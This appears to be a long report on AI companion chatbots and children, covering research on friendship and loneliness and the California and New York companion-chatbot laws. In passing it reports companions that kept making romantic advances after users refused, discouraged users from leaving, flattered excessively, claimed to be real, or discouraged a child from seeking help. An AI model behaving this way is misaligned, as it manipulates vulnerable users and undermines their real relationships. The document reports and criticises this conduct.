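China's Measures forbid companion services from damaging users' real relationships, and OpenAI's Model Spec discourages language that could isolate users. Both rules are based on the assumption that a chatbot can change how people treat each other. It might also change children's idea of what a friend does, what a friend owes them and what a friend may ask of them.

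Researchers have good evidence that many children treat chatbots as social beings, and weaker evidence, mostly from adults, that heavy users spend less time with people. But no one appears to have published an experiment that gave children companions with different personas and then measured how the children behaved with their friends. Researchers therefore don't yet know how much a companion's character changes a child's idea of friendship.

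### What friends teach and companions leave out

Developmental psychologists often call friendship a training ground. A parent will usually put up with a child who sulks or always wants to go first, but another child can play with someone else. So children who want to keep their friends have to take turns, notice what the other person needs, accept a refusal and make up after a quarrel.

Some of this learning seems to carry over into later relationships. *Children will Love Like You Do* followed 164 young people in early to middle adolescence and 272 in late adolescence, surveying each group three times. In both groups, those with better friendships rated their romantic relationships more highly a year later. The researchers link this to the practice friends get with an equal, though an easy-going temperament could also help with both kinds of relationship.

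The same skills may help teenagers at home. In the study *Who plays a more crucial role in adolescent well‐being*, 10- to 18-year-olds who talked more often with their parents also tended to spend more time with friends, and the link grew stronger with age. The researchers suggest that both depend on empathy, listening and clear communication. In ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), Ha, who co-wrote a commentary in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, describes teenagers' moments of connection as "little building blocks" for later relationships. Many of those moments are emotionally charged, which is partly why teenagers learn from them.

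A typical companion gives a child much less practice in these skills than a friend does.

| Skill | How a friend teaches it | What a companion usually does |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | Interrupts, gets bored or has news to tell | Replies at once and returns to the user's subject |
| Noticing the other's needs | Gets tired, hungry or upset for reasons of their own | Has no needs, or acts out a need for the user's attention |
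| Accepting a refusal | Turns down a game, a visit or a request for a secret | Agrees to almost anything its filters allow |
| Quarrelling and making up | May stay angry until the apology is good enough | Forgives quickly, and the user can always start a new chat |

Firmino spent a year researching more than 100 AI companions. In an interview for UNICEF, *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025), Firmino says that unconditional acceptance is comforting but can make it harder for children to develop skills they learn by handling frustration and disagreement.

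A companion can still do part of what a friend does, such as helping a child find words for a feeling or showing what an attentive reply looks like. In the invented case of the 12-year-old whose best friend had gone quiet, the first chatbot helped her prepare a question to ask at lunch. But asking it was harder, because her friend might have said something hurtful or walked away.

A designer could try to fill the gaps by making a companion act as if it had needs. It might say it had heard enough about football, and the child would get some practice in changing the subject for someone else's sake. But the boredom would be fake, and a child who believed it was real might feel guilty about switching the companion off. The designer could avoid this by openly presenting the exercise as a game in which the child practises with a character who is hard to please.

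### Why children treat chatbots as people

*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of under-18s published between 2022 and August 2025. It identified four features of chatbots that encourage anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, intentions or other qualities to something that isn't human.

The chatbots most often had a human-like persona (19 studies), which could include a life story, a voice or simply the word "I". In 16 studies the chatbot offered supportive companionship, for example by introducing itself as the child's AI friend. In 14 it adapted its help to the child, as a patient teacher would. Ten studies used characters that did not look human, including an emu, a tree and a lagoon, and children still treated them as social beings.

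Jayathilake and Ma conclude that coherent, responsive conversation may be enough to make a chatbot seem like a person. If so, a toy maker can't do much to prevent attachment by choosing a robot's face over a human one. The system prompt and the model's tuning probably affect attachment more than the artwork does.

The review groups children's responses into five kinds. In 20 studies, children formed some sort of relationship with the chatbot, which they might treat as a parent, close friend, teacher or teammate. In 12, they explained its failures in human terms, saying that a silent chatbot was tired, hungry or even dead. Another 12 recorded a mixture of courtesy, unkindness and self-doubt. Children said "please" and "thank you", some felt stupid beside the chatbot, and some teenagers insulted or manipulated it to see how it would react.

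In ten studies, children also tested social limits with a chatbot by telling it secrets, asking about its favourite things, or checking whether it remembered what they had said. In eight studies, children could explain that people had programmed the chatbot and still ask whether it was happy. Reminding children that a companion is AI may therefore do little to stop them from treating it as a friend.

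Age seems to affect these responses, but the evidence is patchy. Jayathilake and Ma report that some older children showed awareness of a chatbot's limits, while children in the youngest group, up to about seven, did not. They also report that romantic attachment and deliberate abuse appeared only among adolescents, but both findings come from a single study. Because they assigned children to developmental stages by each study's age range, the stages are a poor guide to any individual child.

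Most of the studies involved one session or a few short ones, usually with an educational chatbot, and 28 of the 35 used OpenAI's models. These studies are good evidence of how children first respond to a chatbot, but they can't show whether children who insult one become ruder to classmates or those who thank one become more considerate.

### What teenagers describe on Reddit

Namvarpour and colleagues analysed Reddit posts about longer relationships. They began with 895,600 posts from 260 communities, searched them for relevant words, and used a language model to pick out posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of the model's teenager labels were correct, but it missed roughly a quarter of the posts it should have found. Nobody verified the writers' ages.

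The search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, so the collection can't show how common such problems are. It is still useful for identifying the kinds of things that can happen.

Many of the benefits came from having somewhere private to try things out. One user found it easier to describe panic through a roleplay scene than to explain it to someone directly. Another tried different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than with a person, and this helped them understand their gender better.

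Some accounts describe changes in what users expected of people. One user reported that the chatbot supplied most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to measure up. This is close to direct testimony that a companion changed someone's idea of friendship, but it is only one person's explanation of their own feelings. Another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot wasn't real.

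Other users told a chatbot to stop making romantic or sexual advances, but it continued. A young person could learn from this that a refusal is negotiable, which is worse than never hearing a refusal at all. Users also described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. A few noticed themselves becoming like the characters they played, or had trouble remembering whether something had happened in a chat or in real life.

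Outages and updates could be very upsetting. One user had a panic attack after finding the site down, and another felt a character had died when an update changed its personality. When characters forgot things, users kept reminding them. Some copied old conversations into new accounts to keep a character going, though one user thought a copy on another service would not feel like the same companion.

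Age restrictions caused a similar loss. One minor who had relied on an app to manage their mental health could no longer use it. Other users wanted platforms to block only sexual content. These accounts are a good reason to give teenagers notice and help them find other support before they lose access to a companion, though they don't show that the restrictions were wrong.

### Experiments with different personas

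The study by Kim and colleagues comes closest to an experiment on persona and friendship. Participants aged 11 to 15 read a warm, friend-like chatbot conversation and a more factual one. The persona had its largest effect on emotional closeness, which participants rated at an average of 3.62 out of 5 for the warm chatbot and 2.83 for the factual one. This is a large effect, with style accounting for about a quarter of the variation in these ratings that other factors in the analysis did not explain. Participants also rated the warm chatbot as more human-like (4.03 against 3.30) and slightly more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64), but these effects were much smaller by the same measure.

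The warm style appealed most to children whose relationships were going less well. Parents rated their children's family relationships on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Children who preferred the warm chatbot scored 46.6, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the factual one. They also reported more anxiety, scoring 51.3 on a similar scale, compared with 44.9 for the factual group. Their friendships with other children scored about four points lower than those of children who liked both chatbots equally.

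The differences between groups are moderate, and the chatbots can't have caused them, since the children had only just read the conversations. The results suggest that a companion promising to be there "anytime" will attract many of the children who have the fewest good friendships to compare it with. The researchers did not measure how participants treated other people afterwards.

A chatbot's written persona may also matter less over time. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already had AI companions tried a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, they saw it in much the same way as their own companions. They may have brought their habits with them, so a child who had never used a companion might respond differently. But someone who talks to a plain assistant often enough could still come to see it as a friend.

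### Does time with a chatbot replace time with people?

A companion could affect a child's friendships simply by taking up time, even if it taught the child nothing false about friendship. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on the largest recent survey of young people, in which Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The results are somewhat reassuring. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of the third who used AI as a companion must have had one too. In most countries, users were more likely to rate the AI's companionship as medium quality than as high or low.

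Gallup found that people who used AI as a companion were lonelier, but could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else explained both. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a study that tried to separate these possibilities by following more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When the researchers measured emotional isolation with a single question, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, the reliable link was from feeling disconnected to using chatbots more.

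Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Both links were weak. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and that difference in time was associated with wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

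The researchers measured in-person time only at the second survey, so chatbots may have taken the place of company, or people with less company may have spent more time on chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had also dropped out, and the statistical corrections can't fully make up for the missing data.

Randomised trials are better at identifying causes, and their results are mixed. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano compared daily chats with a companion chatbot to daily word games. The trial had 183 participants and lasted 21 days, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. Participants who wanted more connection tended to see the chatbot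 as more human, and those who saw it that way reported that it influenced their dealings with people more.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others (β = −0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after they had gone back to AI (β = −0.16). They also met more people and spent longer socialising.

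Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4% of these participants. Without AI, some asked other people for help. A homework question can give a teenager a reason to message a classmate, and even an assistant with no persona can remove that reason. A company could therefore stop its chatbot from claiming to be a friend and still leave children with fewer occasions to make friends.

### Can a chatbot be a friend?

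Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to call an AI companion a friend. The usual objection is that software can't care about anyone. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, accept this and argue that a person can't be a friend to a chatbot either.

For Lott and Hasselberger, friends care about each other's good for its own sake, recognise and welcome that care, and share part of their lives. Something has a good of its own if it can live well or badly and has needs and interests that don't depend on someone else's purposes. People and other animals have such a good, but Lott and Hasselberger argue that existing AI companions do not. A faster model may be better for the user or the company, but it can't be better or worse for the chatbot itself. Someone who understood this could like a companion and find it useful but could not sensibly care about its welfare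 for its own sake.

The argument also applies to weaker ideas of friendship. The roboticist Kate Darling compares relationships with robots to those with pets, noting that people can care for something that doesn't care for them equally in return. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker proposes "e-friendship", a one-way affection for a machine. Lott and Hasselberger reply that even one-way care needs something that can fare well or badly. The argument depends on their claim that current software can't, so anyone who thought an AI system had interests of its own would reject the argument for that system.

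The comparison with pets mostly supports their side. A dog needs water whether or not its owner feels like filling the bowl, and it can be frightened by a game that a child enjoys. The child has to learn that the dog's comfort matters for the dog's sake. An AI companion that claims to be thirsty gives the child a similar task, but nothing suffers if the child ignores it.

Imaginary friends are a harder case for the view that children can learn about friendship only from real friends. Like chatbots, they have no wellbeing of their own, but a child who decides that an imaginary friend is cross has to work out why and how to put things right. Readers may also learn about loyalty from fictional characters, such as two friends in a novel who betray each other.

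Lott and Hasselberger leave open whether people might reasonably treat AI agents as fictional characters, so they can accept these examples. Their argument shows that a child who calls a companion a friend is mistaken about what it is, but the child may still learn something useful from it.

A company shapes what an AI companion or AI toy says, which makes it different from an imaginary friend or an ordinary teddy bear. A novelist can make a character do things the reader hates, but a companion tuned on users' approval will tend to avoid doing things its users hate. A companion would be more like good fiction if it were openly a character, could disagree with the child and let the story end.

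Lott and Hasselberger also warn that tools sold as friends may weaken people's capacity for friendship. A child might get used to receiving attention without giving any. This is a prediction about behaviour, so the philosophical argument can't establish it without evidence from children.

### How a companion might help

The strongest argument for companions is that some children could use them to get closer to people. One user in the Reddit study practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then felt confident enough to tell a crush about their feelings. The practice was useful because it led to a conversation with a person. A developer could support this by having the companion suggest when to stop rehearsing and ask later how the real conversation went.

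Firmino describes a study in which children revealed more about their mental health to a friendly-looking robot than to an adult. Telling a chatbot something may make it easier for a child to say it again to a person, especially if the chatbot encourages them to tell someone they trust. But the child could also feel relieved enough to tell nobody else, and the study's comparison does not show what children do after confiding in a robot.

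Isolated children have the most to gain from chatbots. One chatbot in Jayathilake and Ma's review played a peer with cancer. A seriously ill child may have no classmate who understands that experience, so the chatbot would not be replacing anybody. It may still help less than a person would. In an experiment with 296 first-year university students, described in *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner*, two weeks of contact with a chatbot did less for loneliness and mood than contact with another student. A school or hospital that can introduce two children to each other should probably try that first.

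Trusted adults outside the family may matter too. In Gallup's survey, young people without one were more likely to have none of the types of friendship measured, even after the researchers controlled for age, country and relationships with parents. This is a correlation, but it suggests that an isolated teenager may need a coach, teacher or youth worker more than a better chatbot.

### What researchers would need to measure

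People choose whether to use an AI companion, so users may differ from non-users in other ways. Among students who used one, 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Because users were lonelier to begin with, a simple comparison could make a companion look harmful even if it was helping.

As with the farewell experiments, children could react more or less strongly than the adults studied. Children could be easier to influence because they don't have an adult's decades of friendships to compare with what a chatbot says. But children at school also spend hours a day with classmates who interrupt, refuse and take offence, and this may correct a false idea of friendship faster than a chatbot can create one. A three-week trial is also too short to show how a child's expectations develop over several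 years.

Researchers have asked for longer studies of young people. *Teens, Tech, and Talk*, which examined how adolescents felt after using Snapchat's My AI, calls for research on peer relationships, identity and self-esteem. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes long-term research on young users, especially those at high risk, as a high priority.

To test whether a chatbot's persona affects how children treat their classmates, researchers could give two groups of 12-year-olds equally safe chatbots for a school term, with their parents' consent. One chatbot would agree with the child and always be available. The other would sometimes disagree, end conversations at a set time and suggest talking to a friend. A third group would use neither. Researchers could watch each child work with a classmate who turns down an idea, and ask classmates how well the child shares, listens and makes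 up after an argument. They would do this before the term, at the end and six months later. If the first two groups came to differ, the persona would be the likely cause. If they matched each other but both differed from the third, the time spent with a chatbot would be a better explanation.

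## California's Adam's Law and the other state laws on companion chatbots

American legislators have acted before research has established what companions do to children's friendships. On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, which lists things a companion chatbot may not say to a child and limits how long the two can talk. It is officially called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. By then twelve states had passed a law on companion chatbots, and in October New York passed its second, which restricts companions' behaviour more broadly than California's does.

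### How California got there

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators had to tell users that a chatbot was AI if a reasonable person might think it human, and to publish a protocol for users who talked about suicide or self-harm. When an operator knew that a user was a minor, it also had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. The law did not stop operators from offering a 12-year-old a companion that claimed to understand her better than her friends did.

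Another bill passed in 2025, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (California Legislature, 2025), would have stopped companies from offering children any companion that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm, talking sexually with a child, or putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of facts or safety. An industry coalition replied that no general chatbot could meet this test. For example, tips on healthy eating help most people but might encourage someone with an eating disorder, and the model would have no information about the disorder unless the user mentioned it.

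Newsom vetoed AB 1064, warning that its broad restrictions could unintentionally amount to "a total ban" on chatbots for anyone under 18. He thought teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely and promised to work on a new bill.

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. Child safety and civil society groups objected to its terms and to OpenAI's part in writing them, and the two organizations halted it. SB 1119 built on the measure's framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 1 July analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

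Legislators then made the bill stricter about relationships. The July version barred companions from claiming to be human or conscious, but its list of prohibitions did not mention romance. Two advocacy groups wanted wording closer to a New York bill, and a teachers' union asked for a clear ban on simulating friendship with children. The final text, reproduced by the news organisation CalMatters (2026), covers romance, claims of a special understanding and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, but it does not ban simulating friendship.

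### Who counts as an operator

The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies in ordinary language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to include some general assistants as well as apps sold as companions. The definition excludes customer service bots, certain video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. California separately placed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site.

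California's law defines an "operator" as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state, whoever wrote the persona. This is broader than the technical sense of the word. Character.AI would count as the operator of a character that one of its users invented. A developer that only supplies a model to another company's app probably would not be that app's operator. The app's owner would have to explain how the companion prevents harm, even if the owner knew little about how the model was tuned.

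Colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to staff are exempt. An operator that keeps children out has few duties beyond checking ages and publishing an outline of how it does so.

### How an operator learns who is a child

Operators must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. Apps will usually get this information from the phone. Under another California law, the operating system collects the user's age at setup and sends apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. An operator that receives this signal cannot claim it didn't know the user's age bracket, but a teenager who entered an adult's age at setup may still get the adult version.

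A website often receives no such signal, so the operator must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. Draft regulations would accept methods such as facial analysis or government identification, but a user's own statement would not be enough. When Common Sense Media tested Grok, xAI let children use its companions on the website without asking their age. It could no longer do so in California.

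### What an operator must do before release

Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion, an operator that admits children must assess the risks and document how it reduces them. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe its tests and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify not running other tests. One assessment can cover several similar chatbots.

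A modification is substantial if it "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have qualified, since it changed how the model responded to people's anger and plans. It is less clear whether adding one line to a system prompt would qualify, although doing so can turn a helpful character into a possessive one.

The assessment may miss gradual effects on friendship because it counts psychological harm only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable for a "reasonable child". A 12-year-old who comes to expect friends to reply at any hour has learned something false, but few people would call that severe harm. An industry coalition called the standard nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much.

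The operator must also publish a child safety policy that explains how the companion prevents harm, checks ages, restricts advertising and responds in a crisis. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent (unless that would endanger the child), give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or do both.

### What a companion may not say to a child

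The law deals most directly with a companion's values in a list of 14 kinds of conduct that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. Several match behaviour already documented in products or tests.

| Conduct to prevent with a child | Comparable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | Character.AI characters told testers they were real |
| Expressing or simulating romantic interest | Meta's old rules allowed romantic talk with children |
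| Claiming to understand the child through a special relationship | The invented "closest friend" told a 12-year-old that only it saw how special she was |
| Discouraging breaks or suggesting the child must return often | Companion apps answered goodbyes with lines such as "You're leaving already?" |
| Seeking purchases as necessary to keep the relationship | One woman had to pay for more messages to win back a companion after a quarrel |
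| Praising or flattering out of proportion to the context | GPT-4o flattered users after the April 2025 update |

The match is not always exact. A lawyer could argue that "You're leaving already?" is only a question, and the woman's companion may never have asked her to pay.

The invented prompt that told a chatbot only to keep the conversation going and end with a question would probably pass, because the resulting reply contained no flattery, romance or claim to a special bond. The list also does not mention affection scores or relationship levels, though an operator might have to address them if its own risk assessment identified them as harmful. California bans dark patterns only in the controls and features that the law requires. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), some other states try to prevent chatbots from using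 points or rewards to keep minors engaged.

### Memory, time limits and advertising

By default, a child's companion chatbot cannot use earlier conversations in later ones or send push notifications. A session can last up to an hour, and a child can spend at most two hours a day across one operator's companions. Only a parent can change these settings, through a linked account. The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a child with apps from three companies could still chat for six hours a day.

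The rules on memory are looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. They can return to a stored conversation if the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile. The operator can apparently also turn memory on by default if it has effective controls, for example to stop the companion from bringing up dangerous subjects again, as Meta AI did in Common Sense Media's tests. For younger children, memory is off by default, which also prevents useful memories. If the 12-year-old whose friend had gone quiet planned a talk at lunch, her companion could not ask the next day how it had gone unless a parent had turned memory on.

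Parents must be able to adjust each of these settings and, if the child is under 16, block access altogether. Operators have to promote these controls and test every two years whether children and parents can find and use them.

Operators may not sell children's personal information or use what a child says about themselves to target advertising. They can still show labelled advertisements based on the child's age, approximate location, device or a product they show interest in during that session. A girl who asks about football boots could see an advertisement for boots, but the operator could not choose an advertisement based on her saying she is lonely.

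The law limits other uses of a child's information to what is necessary for the service, safety or legal compliance. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, had asked for an explicit ban on using children's chats for training, but the law does not include one. A company might argue that such training is necessary to maintain the service.

### Audits, penalties and dates

An outside auditor must check whether the operator follows the law. Operators with chatbots already on the market need their first audit by January 2029 and another every two years. They also need one before releasing a modification that their own assessment finds riskier for children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which probably include most that sell only companion chatbots, are exempt until 2032.

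| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, safety policies, default settings and limits on conduct |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for a state system to receive the public's complaints |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of existing companions |
| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller companies ends |

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. In New Mexico, Meta had to pay $5,000 per violation. Families can sue for actual harm if an operator breaks the rules on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, AI notices or conduct, but for emotional harm they must show serious distress. They cannot sue under this provision just because an operator skipped its risk assessment or audit.

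### The twelve states

Tobey and colleagues compared the state laws passed by 1 September 2026, shortly before Newsom signed SB 1119. Laws in California, Hawaii and New York were already in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve states' laws require companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to sources of help. As of that date, all but New York's and Rhode Island's also included special duties towards minors.

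| State | A distinctive rule |
|---|---|
| Washington | Companies must stop chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age |
| Colorado | Companies must use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages |
| Georgia | Age estimation depends on the risk that users will reach features that may produce explicit content |
| Oregon | Companies must use clinical expertise to decide how to help a user who remains suicidal after a referral |
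| Connecticut | Companies may not offer minors a chatbot if they could foresee that it is capable of specified harmful interactions |

Most states that impose duties towards minors require companies to take reasonable measures against sexual content, manipulation and emotional dependence. A company can defend itself by showing that it tested the chatbot, added filters and fixed faults, even if a harmful reply got through. Connecticut's law instead depends on what the chatbot is foreseeably capable of, much as AB 1064 would have.

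The difference matters because a language model can answer the same message in many ways. Suppose a company runs 10,000 test conversations with a simulated lonely 14-year-old and finds three in which the companion discourages her from getting help. Under a reasonable-measures rule, the company could fix the cause, test again and argue that it had done enough. Under Connecticut's rule, those three conversations would be strong evidence that more were foreseeable.

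Even a perfect test result would not prove that the chatbot was incapable of harm. If 10,000 independent tests produced no failures, statisticians could be 95% confident only that the true failure rate was below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service with a million such conversations a day could still produce up to 300 harmful replies in that time. A strict reading of Connecticut's standard could keep every general chatbot away from minors, the result Newsom feared from AB 1064, though a court might read "reasonably foreseeable" less strictly. But the standard gives companies a stronger reason to withhold a doubtful product than a reasonable-measures rule, which may leave an injured child with no claim against a company that was careful.

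### New York's ban on companions that act as friends

On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul said minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends". The law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation. Customer service, research and technical tools are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything outside their purpose.

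The law defines twelve unsafe features. With a minor, a chatbot may not suggest that it is human, is alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character. It also may not imply a personal relationship, present opinions as its own, flatter the user or encourage secrecy. California would allow a companion to tell a 15-year-old "I'm your friend", as long as it avoided romance and claims to a special understanding, but New York would not.

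New York also forbids chatbots from using personal matters that a minor mentioned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Parents could allow a companion to ask how lunch had gone in California but not in New York. The ban on unprompted questions about feelings might prevent a chatbot from checking on a child who had suddenly gone quiet. These rules make it harder for a companion to make a child dependent on it, but they also rule out some ways it might lead the child back to people.

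The ban on fictional characters could affect a school exercise in which a chatbot plays Juliet, since she is human and has emotions. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection and AI policy non-profit, said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The attorney general can issue rules to clarify this and can add to the list other features that simulate companionship. Penalties reach $25,000 per violation.

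### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Levy describes Congress as doing little to regulate AI, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate it. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors nationwide. A year later, LaCasse still described the states as acting in place of the federal government.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm to children. The agency used its power to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. Its questions address what a company wants from a user's relationship with a chatbot more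 directly than California's disclosure rules do, but the answers go to the agency, not to parents.

### What the duties reveal and what stays hidden

Under California's requirements for operators, families can learn a good deal about whether a child is talking to AI and something about how the operator handles safety, but very little about what the company wants.

| What a family could learn | What California requires | What can stay hidden |
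|---|---|---|
| That the child is talking to AI | Repeated notices in language a child understands | Little |
| How the operator handles safety | A safety policy, a crisis protocol and a summary of each audit | The risk assessment, test results and full audit report |
| What the company wants from the relationship | Labels on advertisements | The system prompt, reward signals and targets for use |

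The limits on flattery and requests for money restrict how a company can use a child's attachment. But a company can comply without revealing that it chose one version of a companion because users stayed longer with it.

Under the July version of the bill, operators would have sent every audit report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report on the audits and given approved researchers access to anonymised data. The final law drops all three requirements. Operators send the attorney general a summary and publish a shorter, "high-level" one. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. The legislature's stated reason was to protect companies' proprietary information. That could justify withholding a model's technical details, but it is a weaker reason to withhold how often a companion discouraged a child from seeking help.

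Auditors can see any documents reasonably necessary to check compliance. A company might refuse to show them its reward signals, because the law does not regulate training targets. An auditor could reply that nobody can judge its measures against flattery without knowing whether training rewards flattery. Even if the auditor won that argument, the public summary would not have to mention the reward signals.

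In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies for measures that California's law does not require. According to the committee's analysis, these included keeping decisions about safety separate from revenue and publishing changes to training after a model produced sycophantic replies.

### Objections to the new duties

Age checks affect adults too, because a company cannot identify minors without checking everyone. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* makes this objection to an earlier version of New York's bill. An adult who confides in a companion may not want to submit to a face scan first. California makes checks less intrusive for app users, since the phone passes on only an age bracket, and an operator can avoid checks by treating everyone as a child. New York requires companies to offer a method that needs no government identification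 or keeps the user anonymous to them, and they generally have to delete the age data afterwards. These limits are useful, but adults still have to trust the company or its contractor to follow them.

Companies may also challenge the laws as restrictions on speech. The committee's staff thought the state could restrict AI output that no person had chosen, relying partly on the opinion by Justice Barrett that Judge Conway had drawn on in Garcia's case. The analysis also cites scholars who argue that AI output may count as the speech of people who carefully craft it to express their views. By that reasoning, xAI would have a stronger defence for Ani's jealousy, which it wrote into her prompt, than OpenAI would for flattery that emerged unintentionally from training.

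Time limits and notification settings should be easier to defend than New York's ban on a chatbot's personal opinions, because they apply regardless of what the chatbot says. Vague wording also makes a law harder to defend. American Innovators Network, a group representing start-ups, said California's earlier ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies would invite censorship. Legislators replaced it with a ban on praise "disproportionate to the context", but a judge might still have to decide how much praise is proportionate for, say, a 13-year-old's poem.

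The same group argued that annual risk assessments and audits would cost start-ups too much. The final law requires an assessment only before a release or substantial change, and gives smaller companies their long exemption from audits. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that SB 1119 would overlap with SB 243, and legislators removed the older law's separate duties towards known minors. The audit exemption leaves children less protected, because small or obscure apps do not necessarily treat users more gently. In the farewell experiments, Talkie and PolyBuzz more often tried to keep users from leaving than the better-known Character.AI did.

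OpenAI's support for the law has raised suspicion that the law suits large companies. OpenAI had already built parental controls and an age-estimation system, whereas a start-up would have to pay for both out of a much smaller income. OpenAI also influenced the framework early by helping to write the ballot measure. Children Now, an advocacy group, said the measure contained "numerous loopholes", so the advantage to large companies may have come as much from mild rules as from rules that are expensive to follow.

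The final law favours large companies only in part. They face audits that smaller rivals can avoid until 2032, and trade groups that represent large technology companies opposed the July version unless legislators amended it. OpenAI was not on the committee's list of supporters at that stage, but the company probably benefits from the law's definition of operator. If a start-up builds a children's companion on OpenAI's model, the start-up must assess the risk of flattery and answer for it in court, even if the flattery came from OpenAI's tuning.

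## Who should decide a companion's values, and what should be disclosed

A companion that talks with children about their lives has to favour something, so a company cannot avoid the argument over its values by making it pleasant and leaving right and wrong to the family. New York's law suggests that approach by forbidding chatbots to present opinions to minors as their own.

### Why a companion cannot be neutral

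Suppose an 11-year-old tells an AI companion that her best friend has passed on a secret, and asks what to do. If the companion suggests forgiving the friend, it favours loyalty. If it suggests telling the friend how much this hurt, it favours honesty over keeping the peace. If it suggests sitting with other people for a while, it favours independence.

Answers that look neutral also favour some values over others. Asking "What do you think?" implies that the girl should settle the quarrel herself, while some families would want her to ask her grandmother first. A list of options puts one of them first and presumably leaves out revenge. Refusing to discuss friends leaves her without the advice she asked for. An operator who writes no instructions doesn't avoid the problem either, because the model's tuning will then determine the answer, which perhaps nobody has examined.

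A sceptic could reply that neutrality comes in degrees. Good teachers keep their politics to themselves but still stop children from mocking a classmate who is crying, and a companion could do the same. That narrows the problem, but somebody still has to decide which questions a companion should stay neutral on, and families disagree about that.

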